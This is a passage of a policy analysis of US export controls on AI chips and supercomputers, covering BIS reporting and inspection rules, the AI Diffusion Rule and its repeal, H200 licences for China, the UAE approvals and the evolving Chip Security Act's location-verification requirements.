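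As of July 2026, *High performance computers*, part of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still required exporters to send BIS a report after shipping a computer above the current threshold to a Tier 3 country. The report gives the computer's serial number and the end user's address, and must be sent to Washington by courier. Nobody has to update it if the computer moves. It is less clear whether BIS still visits every computer covered.

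### Permission and command

The supercomputer safeguards show that BIS can write demanding data conditions without an order from Congress. They also show that an administration can easily make such conditions irrelevant by removing the need for a licence, as the 1996 rules did for many of the sales that worried Congress.

The 1997 law restored a review of those sales and made inspections more common. Commerce checked 27 per cent of the computers it was ordered to check, and 52 per cent of those outside China, compared with 6 per cent of the licences in the later study. The comparison is rough because the first two figures count computers and the third counts licences for all kinds of goods. Under the mandate, Commerce also had to explain every missed inspection, so GAO could list the reasons country by country.

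An order to BIS could not secure its inspectors access to sites in China. Sections 1211 to 1215 provided no money for inspectors and did not require buyers to admit them. They also set no deadline for visits, whereas the Chip Security Act sets deadlines for the Commerce Department. The most practical remedy was BIS's own 1999 rule, which required exporters to obtain the Chinese certificate before shipping, when the buyer was still waiting for the computer and had a reason to cooperate.

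A mandate for AI chips would work better if it followed that example and allowed a chip to be sold only if it could be verified. It should also let BIS adjust the threshold quickly. The 1997 law did neither at first, and Commerce spent the law's early years explaining why it had not visited computers that it could not reach or no longer wanted to control.

### Where AI chips differ

Location data would do more to address the main worry about AI chips than it did for supercomputers. In the 1990s, American companies could lawfully sell many computers to civilian buyers in China, and officials worried that a machine might be used for weapons work without being moved. The usual worry about AI chips is that they have been moved, for instance that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China.

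The Commerce Department struggled to visit 390 computers in a year, while Nvidia's tracking software already covers more than 100,000 processors. No inspection agency could visit that many, so most checks would have to be automatic.

A 2000 GAO report described a proposal to attach a monitoring device to each exported computer that would automatically report to the United States. Government and industry experts objected that the buyer would have to cooperate, foreign customers might buy elsewhere, and anyone left alone with the device could tamper with it. They also doubted that the government had the resources to run the system. A key inside the chip is harder to tamper with than an attached device, and checking a short signed reply takes far fewer resources than monitoring a computer's work. The objections about cooperation and lost sales still apply.

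Clustering is less of a loophole now because BIS controls the chips as well as the finished machines. If a buyer links 1,000 controlled chips, each one should be subject to a location check. A buyer could still build a cluster from weaker, uncontrolled chips, which no location condition would cover.

BIS has also lost a source of leverage. Its supercomputer safeguards could require the exporter to do all maintenance and control the spare parts, so a buyer who broke the rules risked having a machine that nobody would repair. An AI server may end up with an owner its manufacturer doesn't know about, who can replace a broken chip with another smuggled one.

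## The data centre programme of 2024 and the AI Diffusion Rule

Eighteen years after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted its list of supercomputer safeguards, it again wrote detailed reporting duties for foreign owners of powerful computers. In October 2024 its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centres apply to become validated end users. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule extended this approach to companies operating across most of the world. No statute required BIS to write either rule.

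### What an applicant disclosed

BIS already had a validated end user programme for buyers in China and India. The 2024 rule opened a new branch of it to data centres in any country where AI chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. Applicants had to describe:

- their current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it;
- any dealings with organisations on US sanctions and export control lists;
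- the physical security of each site and the rules on staff access;
- their information security, including how much computing power each use required;
- their network design, service providers and suppliers;
- their export control training and compliance procedures.

The host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then reviewed the application. If the committee agreed, BIS sent a letter listing the items the data centre could receive and any conditions. BIS's examples of conditions included keeping out staff who worked for companies on the Entity List and limiting the computing power sold to countries of concern.

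The application stayed binding after approval. BIS treated its contents as "continuing representations", so the data centre had to report any material change promptly.

### Inventories, visits and revocation

Every January and July, an approved data centre had to send BIS an inventory of the controlled items it had received, with the date each arrived and who took delivery. It also had to describe how it used its computing power and what each customer did with it.

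Companies that reexported equipment to the data centre had to file their own reports twice a year. If a distributor in Singapore reported sending 4,000 servers but the data centre's inventory listed only 3,600, BIS could see from the two reports that 400 were missing. It couldn't detect the shortfall if the data centre copied the distributor's figure. The rule didn't require the inventory to include serial numbers or anyone to switch a machine on, so a data centre could have counted dummy servers as real ones without creating a discrepancy between the reports.

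On-site reviews offered a partial remedy. The committee considered whether an applicant had agreed to visits by US officials. An approved data centre had to let BIS review its records on request, including on site. The buyer therefore consented to inspections before it received any chips, an advantage BIS had lacked with many supercomputers in China.

The rule also allowed a data centre to move the equipment within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and required separate permission to send it abroad.

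BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval "entirely or in part". The rule did not list grounds for doing so or provide for a hearing. Revocation would stop further deliveries under the approval, but the rule had no procedure for recovering chips that had already arrived.

If BIS stopped requiring a licence for an item, the data centre no longer had to obey the conditions attached to that item, although BIS could still review the old records. An administration could therefore end those conditions for many buyers at once by relaxing the control on the item, much as the 1996 changes did for supercomputers.

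### Approvals for whole companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for most sales to companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The bureau wanted worldwide licensing partly for "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips.

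For most other countries, BIS planned to license a total of 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Validated end users could exceed that quota, and the rule created two kinds of approval for them.

National approval covered one company in one country. The company's ceiling there started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 H100s in 2027.

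Universal approval was for companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies. A single approval let a company build data centres almost anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries, within these limits:

- It could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the allies.
- It could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group.
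- A US company could place no more than 50 per cent outside the United States.

The percentages applied to all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

### Why the limits depended on location data

Suppose an American cloud company with universal approval owns a million H100s and is within every limit. It then moves 10,000 of them from Jakarta to Kuala Lumpur, which puts it over a limit.

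| Place | Chips before the move | Chips after the move | Share after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 600,000 | 600,000 | 60% |
| Allies | 225,000 | 225,000 | 22.5% |
| Malaysia | 65,000 | 75,000 | 7.5% |
| Indonesia | 60,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
| Brazil | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5% |

The company is now over the 7 per cent limit in Malaysia. Its purchases haven't changed, and the original export records still show 65,000 chips going to Malaysia and 60,000 to Indonesia. It didn't need a new licence, because universal approval let a company move chips between its own approved sites. The rule required 60 days' notice of such a move, but a company that wanted to hide the breach could withhold the notice.

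BIS would need to know the chips' current location. An inspector could count the chips in Malaysia, or a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur could time their replies. A reply within 2 milliseconds from a chip registered in Jakarta, nearly 1,200 km away, would show that it had been moved, because a signal could not travel to Jakarta and back that quickly.

Even an accurate count in Malaysia wouldn't show whether the company was within the limit, because the limit is a share of its worldwide total. If the company claimed to own 1,080,000 chips, its 75,000 in Malaysia would be only 6.9 per cent. Chips that Americans buy for use in the United States leave no export record, so BIS would need a reliable count of those as well.

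National approvals had fixed ceilings, which made the arithmetic easier but allowed a different kind of cheating. Chips stopped counting towards the ceiling when a company lost, broke, moved or sold them. A company with 40,000 chips could report some as broken, sell them to a smuggler and order replacements. At the replacement rate in the Illinois study, about 180 of its chips would fail in a year, so reporting 2,000 failures would look suspicious, but reporting 300 might not. A timing check could expose the false report only if a supposedly broken chip later responded to a landmark.

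### What BIS would have received

The Diffusion Rule required more detailed reports than the 2024 programme. Twice a year, each validated end user had to give BIS a "complete facility-specific chip accounting", including chips it had bought, transferred, installed, lost or resold. The clause on installed chips was poorly drafted. Read literally, it left out the countries where the 7 per cent limit applied, although the word "complete" suggests that BIS wanted them included.

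A company with universal approval also had to notify BIS 180 days before it sent chips to a new data centre. All validated end users had to track chips in transit, check them on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. They had to tell BIS if they failed to meet any requirement, and keep the related records for five years.

The two rules therefore covered four of the five levels of data access: stored records, records on request, periodic reports and reports when something went wrong. The 2024 programme was weaker on the last, since it required reports of material changes but set no deadline for reporting a missing chip. Neither rule gave BIS the fifth level, live access.

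The Diffusion Rule came closest to chip tracking in one line of its application form. A company seeking national approval had to explain how it could verify that its chips had not left the country, "e.g. from the ping times to nearby secure servers". Alan Estevez had questioned whether mandatory tracking was workable in March 2024, but ten months later BIS offered this timing check as an example in an official rule. The example is better evidence of BIS's interest in such technology than Estevez's answer that BIS thought it could take the technology into account when approving buyers.

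This fell short of a data access condition because the applicant had to describe its ability to check, but didn't have to run the checks on a schedule or send BIS the results. BIS could add requirements to a national approval if the country posed particular risks. For universal approvals, its own rule barred it from demanding anything beyond its published guidelines before granting one, and those guidelines didn't mention timing checks. BIS therefore had no way to require the checks when first approving the largest American cloud companies.

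The AI Diffusion Rule still required inventory reports to be sent in a marked package, even though it told exporters using one of its new exceptions to email their certificates.

### The legal authority BIS cited

Both rules relied on sections 4812 and 4813(a) of ECRA. BIS cited all sixteen clauses of section 4813(a) together and named a few powers, including the power to require licences "or other authorizations" and the catch-all in clause (16). It didn't single out clause (8), which lets it obtain information, or say which clause supported the inventory reports. Someone challenging the rules in court could have asked for a better explanation.

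However, these duties applied to companies that had chosen to seek approval. Under the 2024 rule, a company that disliked the terms could still apply for ordinary licences, and being refused validated status didn't disqualify it from getting them. The rules are therefore strong examples of BIS giving easier access to chips in exchange for data, but weaker precedents for imposing the same duties on every buyer.

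BIS used ECRA's exemption from the APA to put both rules into effect without first inviting comments. It accepted that the Paperwork Reduction Act applied. For the 2024 rule, however, it named only an existing approval for licence applications and similar filings, and expected just ten applications. That approval doesn't obviously cover inventories sent twice a year, so a data centre facing a penalty for a missing report might have had a defence.

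### From non-enforcement to repeal

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, whose policies it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The main reporting duties for validated end users therefore never came into use.

The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that BIS sent the White House a final rule for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March. BIS had earlier described this rulemaking as a plan to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and replace them with a simpler framework.

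GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May, confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Commerce had argued that its announcement was only the first step towards repeal. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final but found that the refusal to enforce the rule was final. The announcement therefore counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. Congress can use special procedures to reject a new rule, but a rejection has to become law, so a president can veto it.

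GAO's decision did not lead BIS to start enforcing the Diffusion Rule. For the most powerful chips, the rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for buyers with a headquarters or parent in Macau or an embargoed country into its new worldwide licensing section. When BIS stopped enforcing that section, some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) addressed this question less than three weeks after GAO's decision.

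BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it had not. Sellers still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, even though BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement for other buyers there. Genuine data centre operators that were otherwise following the rules could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice from BIS. In June, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covered the ".z" products containing these chips.

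The November 2026 rule on remote access formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). It also restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have had much say in the replacement. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, a White House body, wrote the replacement. A location rule issued by BIS would likewise depend on support from the rest of the administration.

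A press release suspended the Diffusion Rule, but its formal repeal took another eighteen months. Companies that had started preparing for the rule could not be sure their work would be useful. Chip designers and cloud companies might be reluctant to build a tracking system for a regulation that the next administration could abandon.

The 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies survived the change of administration, and BIS reaffirmed it while refusing to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The requirement was aimed at China, whereas the Diffusion Rule also limited where American companies could build and how much computing power friendly countries could buy. A location requirement limited to high-risk sales would probably last longer than one that applied worldwide.

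### Whether the data centre programme survives

The programme of October 2024 is probably still in force. BIS created it separately from the Diffusion Rule, and the May 2025 announcement concerned that rule. But the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the programme to create the universal and national approvals. Repealing those changes should bring back the 2024 version, though BIS didn't mention the programme when it announced the November rule.

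It is also uncertain whether BIS has approved any data centre. BIS must name approved buyers in Supplement No. 7 to part 748 of the EAR, so outsiders can follow this programme more easily than the confidential conditions in individual licences. The list published with the 2024 rule contained only buyers approved under the older programme for China and India, such as Samsung's chip factory in Xi'an. Any later approval of a data centre should appear there.

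Non-enforcement also gave many data centres little reason to apply. Malaysia and Singapore were outside the older country-based controls, so most buyers there could get chips without a licence and had nothing to gain from sending BIS their customer lists. The November rule changes that for buyers without a US parent. If the 2024 terms are back in force, a Malaysian data centre can now accept inspections and report its inventory twice a year instead of applying for a licence for every shipment.

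## Chip approvals for China and the Gulf

BIS approved large chip sales to China and the Gulf without the chip inventories that the Diffusion Rule would have required. In January 2026 it created a way to get licences for chips bound for China. In July it let named buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) receive chips without a licence. Neither rule requires anyone to report where a chip is after delivery.

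### The conditions for China

Before 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, so it almost always refused them. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The best known is Nvidia's H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. To qualify for this review, the exporter must meet these conditions:

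- **Supply.** Sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers.
- **Volume.** The total processing performance exported to China and Macau is no more than 50 per cent of what the exporter has shipped to US customers in the same chip.
- **End use.** The chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no forbidden party will get remote access to them.
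- **Customer checks.** The buyer describes how it screens customers who want remote access.
- **Remote users.** The exporter lists the buyer's intended cloud customers that are based in, or owned from, China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- **Trained models.** A cloud provider won't pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.
- **Physical security.** The exporter describes how the buyer protects the site.
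- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory checks every shipment in the United States before export.

Under the volume limit, if Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it may export up to 500,000 to China, a third of the combined total. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as keeping at least half the supply for the US market, but the formula in the rule keeps at least two-thirds.

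The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. It can test a sample of each batch rather than every chip. Because the new policy covers only exports from the United States, chips made in Taiwan must pass through the country on their way to China. Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* describes this detour as a way to help inspectors trace the chips. The detour is also meant to raise money for the government. President Trump had said the government would take 25 per cent of the revenue from H200 sales to China, and in January he put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of chips in this class, with exemptions for most American uses.

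The stop in the United States would be a convenient time to record each chip's serial number and public key, but the rule doesn't require either.

None of the conditions requires location data after delivery. The exporter files its certifications through BIS's online licensing system before the chips leave. BIS may "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. This could include a timing check, but the rule doesn't require the buyer to keep its chips connected so that they can respond to one. As in the data centre programme, the exporter must report any material change it learns of, but this duty doesn't require it to look for changes.

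BIS had some reason to ask about users instead of places. A chip licensed for China is supposed to be in China, and a timing check accurate to 20 miles can't distinguish a commercial data centre from a military institute in the same city. The check could still show that a chip had moved to another part of the country or stopped replying.

### What the issued licences contain

Outsiders know about the licences mostly from press reports and Congress. *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, a February 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard, describes a dispute over one of the first licences. The US government was willing to let ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted some of the conditions as drafted, including the customer check. Nvidia described itself as an intermediary between the government and the customers who would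 have to comply.

A location condition would cause the same problem. BIS would impose it on Nvidia as the licence holder, but only the buyer could keep the chips switched on and let inspectors in.

By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies under licences that let each buy up to 75,000 H200s, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. James (2026) later put the limit at 100,000 each in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

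The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. If all the approved chips were H200s, Nvidia would need to have shipped about 1.76 million to American customers before it could export them all. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Being on that list doesn't by itself block a sale under the EAR, which define military users separately.

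The committee's announcement gives no licence conditions, and none of the press accounts mentions a duty to report a chip's location after delivery. A confidential licence could contain one, but Beijing would probably have objected to such a term, and news of it would likely have emerged during the negotiations with Nvidia.

Some approvals suggest BIS lacked reliable location information even before shipment. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that the Commerce Department had approved to assemble H200s into servers. Its listed address in Beijing was empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The newspaper had earlier found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra. BIS told the newspaper it carefully reviews all applications for national security risks.

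An empty office doesn't prove diversion, since a company can do its assembly elsewhere. But if the licence had required the chips to respond to a landmark server from a declared site, New Matrix would have had to name a real site, and an inspector could have visited it before the chips arrived.

### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

Few H200s reached the Chinese mainland in the months after the approvals. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. Beijing had told Chinese technology companies to wait. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

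In November, Reuters put the number of H200s in Hong Kong at about 600,000, according to Times of AI. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carries a Reuters account of Colette Kress's remarks on an earnings call. Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive that month when Jensen Huang resigned, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and was no longer shipping them.

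$2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, or the estimate may be wrong. A register that matched serial numbers to sites would help BIS find out, but a timing check wouldn't, because chips stored in a warehouse can't respond to it.

### From licences to a list in the UAE

The Gulf approvals began with ordinary licensing in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but its statement didn't specify them. The reports might cover the location of every chip or only the total number installed.

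Saudi buyers still need licences, so BIS can add a location condition to the next one it issues to Humain. In the UAE, BIS has largely given up that option. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 and lets three groups receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
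- G42 and Core42, a related cloud company.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, along with their subsidiaries.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects both to become American companies by then. If they don't, they must apply again to keep their status. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

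Unlisted buyers in the UAE still need a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* criticises press reports that described the whole country as licence-free. BIS's end-use and end-user rules still apply to listed buyers, so a sale to one of them could need a licence if it would support a forbidden military project.

The rule does not require inventory reports, inspections or verification of the chips' location. BIS gave no address for G42 or Core42, marking the address column of the list "reserved" for both. BIS does keep an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with the authorities there. Its announcement, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), mentions the UAE's promises to prevent diversion and to invest in American data centres, but no promise to share location data.

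BIS's announcement of the November rule on remote access doesn't mention the UAE, so the July approvals are probably still in force.

### What happens to a data duty without a licence

The July rule probably also ended G42's "rigorous" reporting requirements from November 2025 for chips it already had, unless a separate agreement preserved them. Under section 750.7(i) of the EAR, a licence condition stops binding licence holders and foreign buyers once the goods can be exported without a licence, if the condition wouldn't apply to a licence-free export. G42 would still be liable for any violation before the rule.

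The UAE rule also opened a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization to the UAE government and the listed American companies for other sensitive goods. Users of this exception must meet conditions and keep records. Chips for the listed buyers need neither a licence nor the exception, as the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains, so BIS has less control over them than it would have had under a licence exception.

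BIS would therefore need to put a duty to supply location data somewhere else. Where it puts the duty affects what it can do if the buyer stops sending the data.

| Where the duty sits | Who owes it | What BIS can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | The licence holder, and the buyer if the condition covers it | Impose a penalty, or suspend or revoke the licence |
| Terms of an exception or approved list | Companies that use it | Require a licence for later sales, and penalise sales that break the terms |
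| Contract with the chip supplier | The buyer | Nothing directly, though the supplier can stop selling or sue |
| Agreement between governments | The foreign government | Raise it through diplomats, or remove buyers from the list |

A contract could require G42 to run Nvidia's tracking software and share the results. But Nvidia would decide whether to enforce the contract against one of its biggest customers. BIS could subpoena the data from Nvidia, or require Nvidia to pass them on as a term of the approved list.

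An agreement between governments, by contrast, could secure the cooperation of local police and customs officers, but a US court couldn't normally fine a private data centre for breaking its government's promise. The two approaches can be combined. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the companies made a binding agreement on security safeguards and gave assurances about it to the US and UAE governments.

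BIS could also impose the duty by a general rule, most simply by amending the UAE list so that buyers keep their status only if they report. The expiry in April 2027 is a natural time to do this for G42 and Core42, provided BIS acts before they become American companies with a stronger claim to permanent approval.

The UAE defence ministry would be a harder case because few armed forces would tell another country's trade regulator where they keep their computers. BIS approved the ministry without asking for this information.

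### China's summons and Nvidia's answer

China objected to chip tracking before BIS wrote any of these rules. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how, in April 2025, the Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within US export limits for China, and allowed them again three months later. Soon afterwards, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to get into a device or control it.

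The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either feature.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post on 5 August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never have backdoors or kill switches, because hackers could exploit them. He rejected a comparison with the "find my phone" feature, saying that phone owners choose to use it and control it themselves.

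That distinction has become harder for Nvidia to maintain since it decided to make its tracking software compulsory for overseas neoclouds. A Chinese buyer could reasonably ask how long its use of the software would remain voluntary.

The Chinese regulator treated tracking and remote control as one threat, although a timing check does not let anyone control the chip. A buyer could limit the risk further by routing every check through its own computer and blocking all other messages from the chip.

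Still, the suspicion has some basis. The buyer can't easily confirm that the chip's firmware does nothing else, and future updates could add functions. Some American proposals include features that would slow or disable a chip abroad. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch diversion to China. Independent audits of the firmware would help with the technical worry, but probably not the political one.

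Beijing also restricts imports. In early 2026 it approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent but attached its own conditions, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. One source told Reuters that the terms were so restrictive that customers weren't placing orders. A sale to China therefore needs permission from both governments, and Beijing could refuse it because of a location condition that satisfies Washington.

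### When foreign law forbids the report

Chinese law may prevent a buyer from complying even if it wants to. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Serious violations can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and an order to suspend business. Article 32 of the Export Control Law of 2020 forbids sending export control information abroad if doing so could endanger China's security or interests.

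If a licence required Alibaba to send BIS a monthly file of its H200s' locations, a cautious company would ask for permission first, because BIS investigates smuggling and imposes penalties as well as issuing licences. Alibaba could still argue that the bureau's licensing staff aren't a law enforcement agency. BIS already requires a list of remote users, which could raise the same problem even though it contains no chip locations.

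Other countries' laws are less likely to prohibit the report outright. Most general data protection laws cover information about people, and a list of chip identities and data centres need not name anyone. A government could still treat the locations of important data centres as secret for security reasons.

In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a foreign statute forbidding disclosure doesn't remove an American court's power to order a party under its jurisdiction to disclose information. This helps BIS if Nvidia or an American cloud company holds the location data, but it is of little use against a Chinese buyer with no business in the United States.

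BIS could avoid much of the conflict by requiring the buyer, before shipment, to obtain its government's written consent to the reports, as it did with Chinese end-user certificates for supercomputers in 1999. BIS could deny the licence if Beijing refused. The buyer wouldn't get the chips, but it also wouldn't have to choose later between breaking Chinese law and breaking the licence.

Another option is to collect less data from inside the country. A landmark server in South Korea or Japan could time a chip's reply directly. Only a fresh signature would leave China, and the server's operator would estimate the location. Alibaba could then argue that it had handed over no stored data, though no Chinese court appears to have tested that argument. The distance would also make the estimate rough, so a check on a chip in Beijing might show only that it was somewhere in northern China or a neighbouring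 country.

Under a policy adopted in October 2022, if a government blocks a requested inspection of delivered chips for 60 days, BIS can put the company that received them on its Unverified List. Listing subjects the company's purchases to extra paperwork and removes its access to licence exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. China allowed more inspections in the weeks after the policy was adopted, and in December 2022 BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after completing its checks.

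That threat worked when the companies wanted more American goods. It would be less effective for H200s now, because Nvidia is no longer shipping them and Beijing is encouraging buyers to choose Chinese chips.

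## The Chip Security Act

BIS approved chip exports to China and the Gulf without requiring anyone to report where the chips were after delivery. The Chip Security Act would order the Commerce Department to require some way of checking on exported chips. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times since May 2025, and the annual defence bill released on 8 December 2026 includes a version. The first bills would have required exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Later versions let Commerce choose among several ways of detecting diversion, including audits that collect no signal from the chips.

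### The bills and the committee vote

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (S. 1705) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the matching House bill (H.R. 3447). Four of its seven co-sponsors were Democrats.

A draft substitute dated 15 July 2025, also titled the *Chip Security Act*, would have replaced the whole text of the House bill. In August, Huizenga drafted a House amendment (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*) to attach the measure to that year's defence bill.

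The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which is responsible for export controls, approved a further revision of the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that afternoon, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the result as 42–0. The count must come from a recorded vote, because voice votes are not counted. Both accounts can be right, since House committees often follow a voice vote with a recorded vote later the same day if a member asks for one. The final result was most likely 42–0, and neither account mentions opposition.

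In June 2026 Huizenga offered another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the fiscal 2027 defence bill. It is close to the committee's text, but a few wording changes give Commerce more discretion.

### How the versions compare

The committee text column in this table follows the clauses quoted and described in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). A dash marks a point that Rehman does not cover.

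| | May 2025 bills | July 2025 draft | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | 3A090, 4A090, 3A001.z, 4A003.z and similar items | The same, but Commerce may limit them to products marketed for AI data centres | Advanced chips | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and similar items, for data centres only |
| Deadline for the main duty | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
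| What the method must do | Verify location | Verify location | Verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | The same as the committee text |
| Permitted methods | Any feasible technique | Audits, company certifications, timing checks or others | Audits, timing checks or others | Audits, company statements, timing checks or others |
| Who holds the data | Not specified; Commerce may keep a record | The same | The same | The same |
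| Who reports what to BIS | Licence holders report credible information about diversion or tampering | The same | A rule must require reports of failed checks | A rule may require reports of failed checks |
| Later security studies | One within a year, then yearly reviews | One within two years, then yearly reviews | One within two years | One within two years, then yearly for three years |
| Penalties | None specified | None specified | — | Those in ECRA |

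The December text is missing from the table because news reports describe only its general purpose. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports "new requirements for businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling" but doesn't give the deadline, the permitted methods or the reporting rules.

### From location to diversion

Every version uses the term "chip security mechanism", but its purpose has changed. Under S. 1705, the mechanism could take almost any form, including software, hardware or a physical safeguard, but it had to "implement location verification". Companies also had to ensure that each chip was "outfitted with" the mechanism before export. This most naturally means that the mechanism had to accompany the product, so a later visit by an auditor wouldn't have been enough.

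The July draft changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". The mechanism still had to verify location, but it could now be an auditor's visit or a company's inventory procedure, both of which the draft listed. The draft also gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days.

The committee dropped that requirement. Its text calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern. The June amendment defines such destinations as countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds.

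Suppose BIS licenses a server for Kuala Lumpur and the buyer moves it to Jakarta without permission. Under S. 1705, a licence holder who learned of the move would have to report it because the server was in the wrong place. Under the later texts, a reply from Jakarta could confirm that the server had not gone to a destination of concern, unless Commerce had added Indonesia to the list. BIS might not learn of the move, even though the server could be on its way to a Chinese buyer.

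The newer standard is easier for a timing check to meet. A landmark server only has to rule out the embargoed countries, not place the chip at a particular site. The check can therefore work with slower connections and fewer landmarks. But BIS loses an early warning when a chip has left its approved site and hasn't yet reached China.

The June amendment weakened the duty further. The committee's text requires verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June version requires it only to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce sends to Congress within 210 days of enactment. If Commerce recommended yearly audits, the law would require little more than that.

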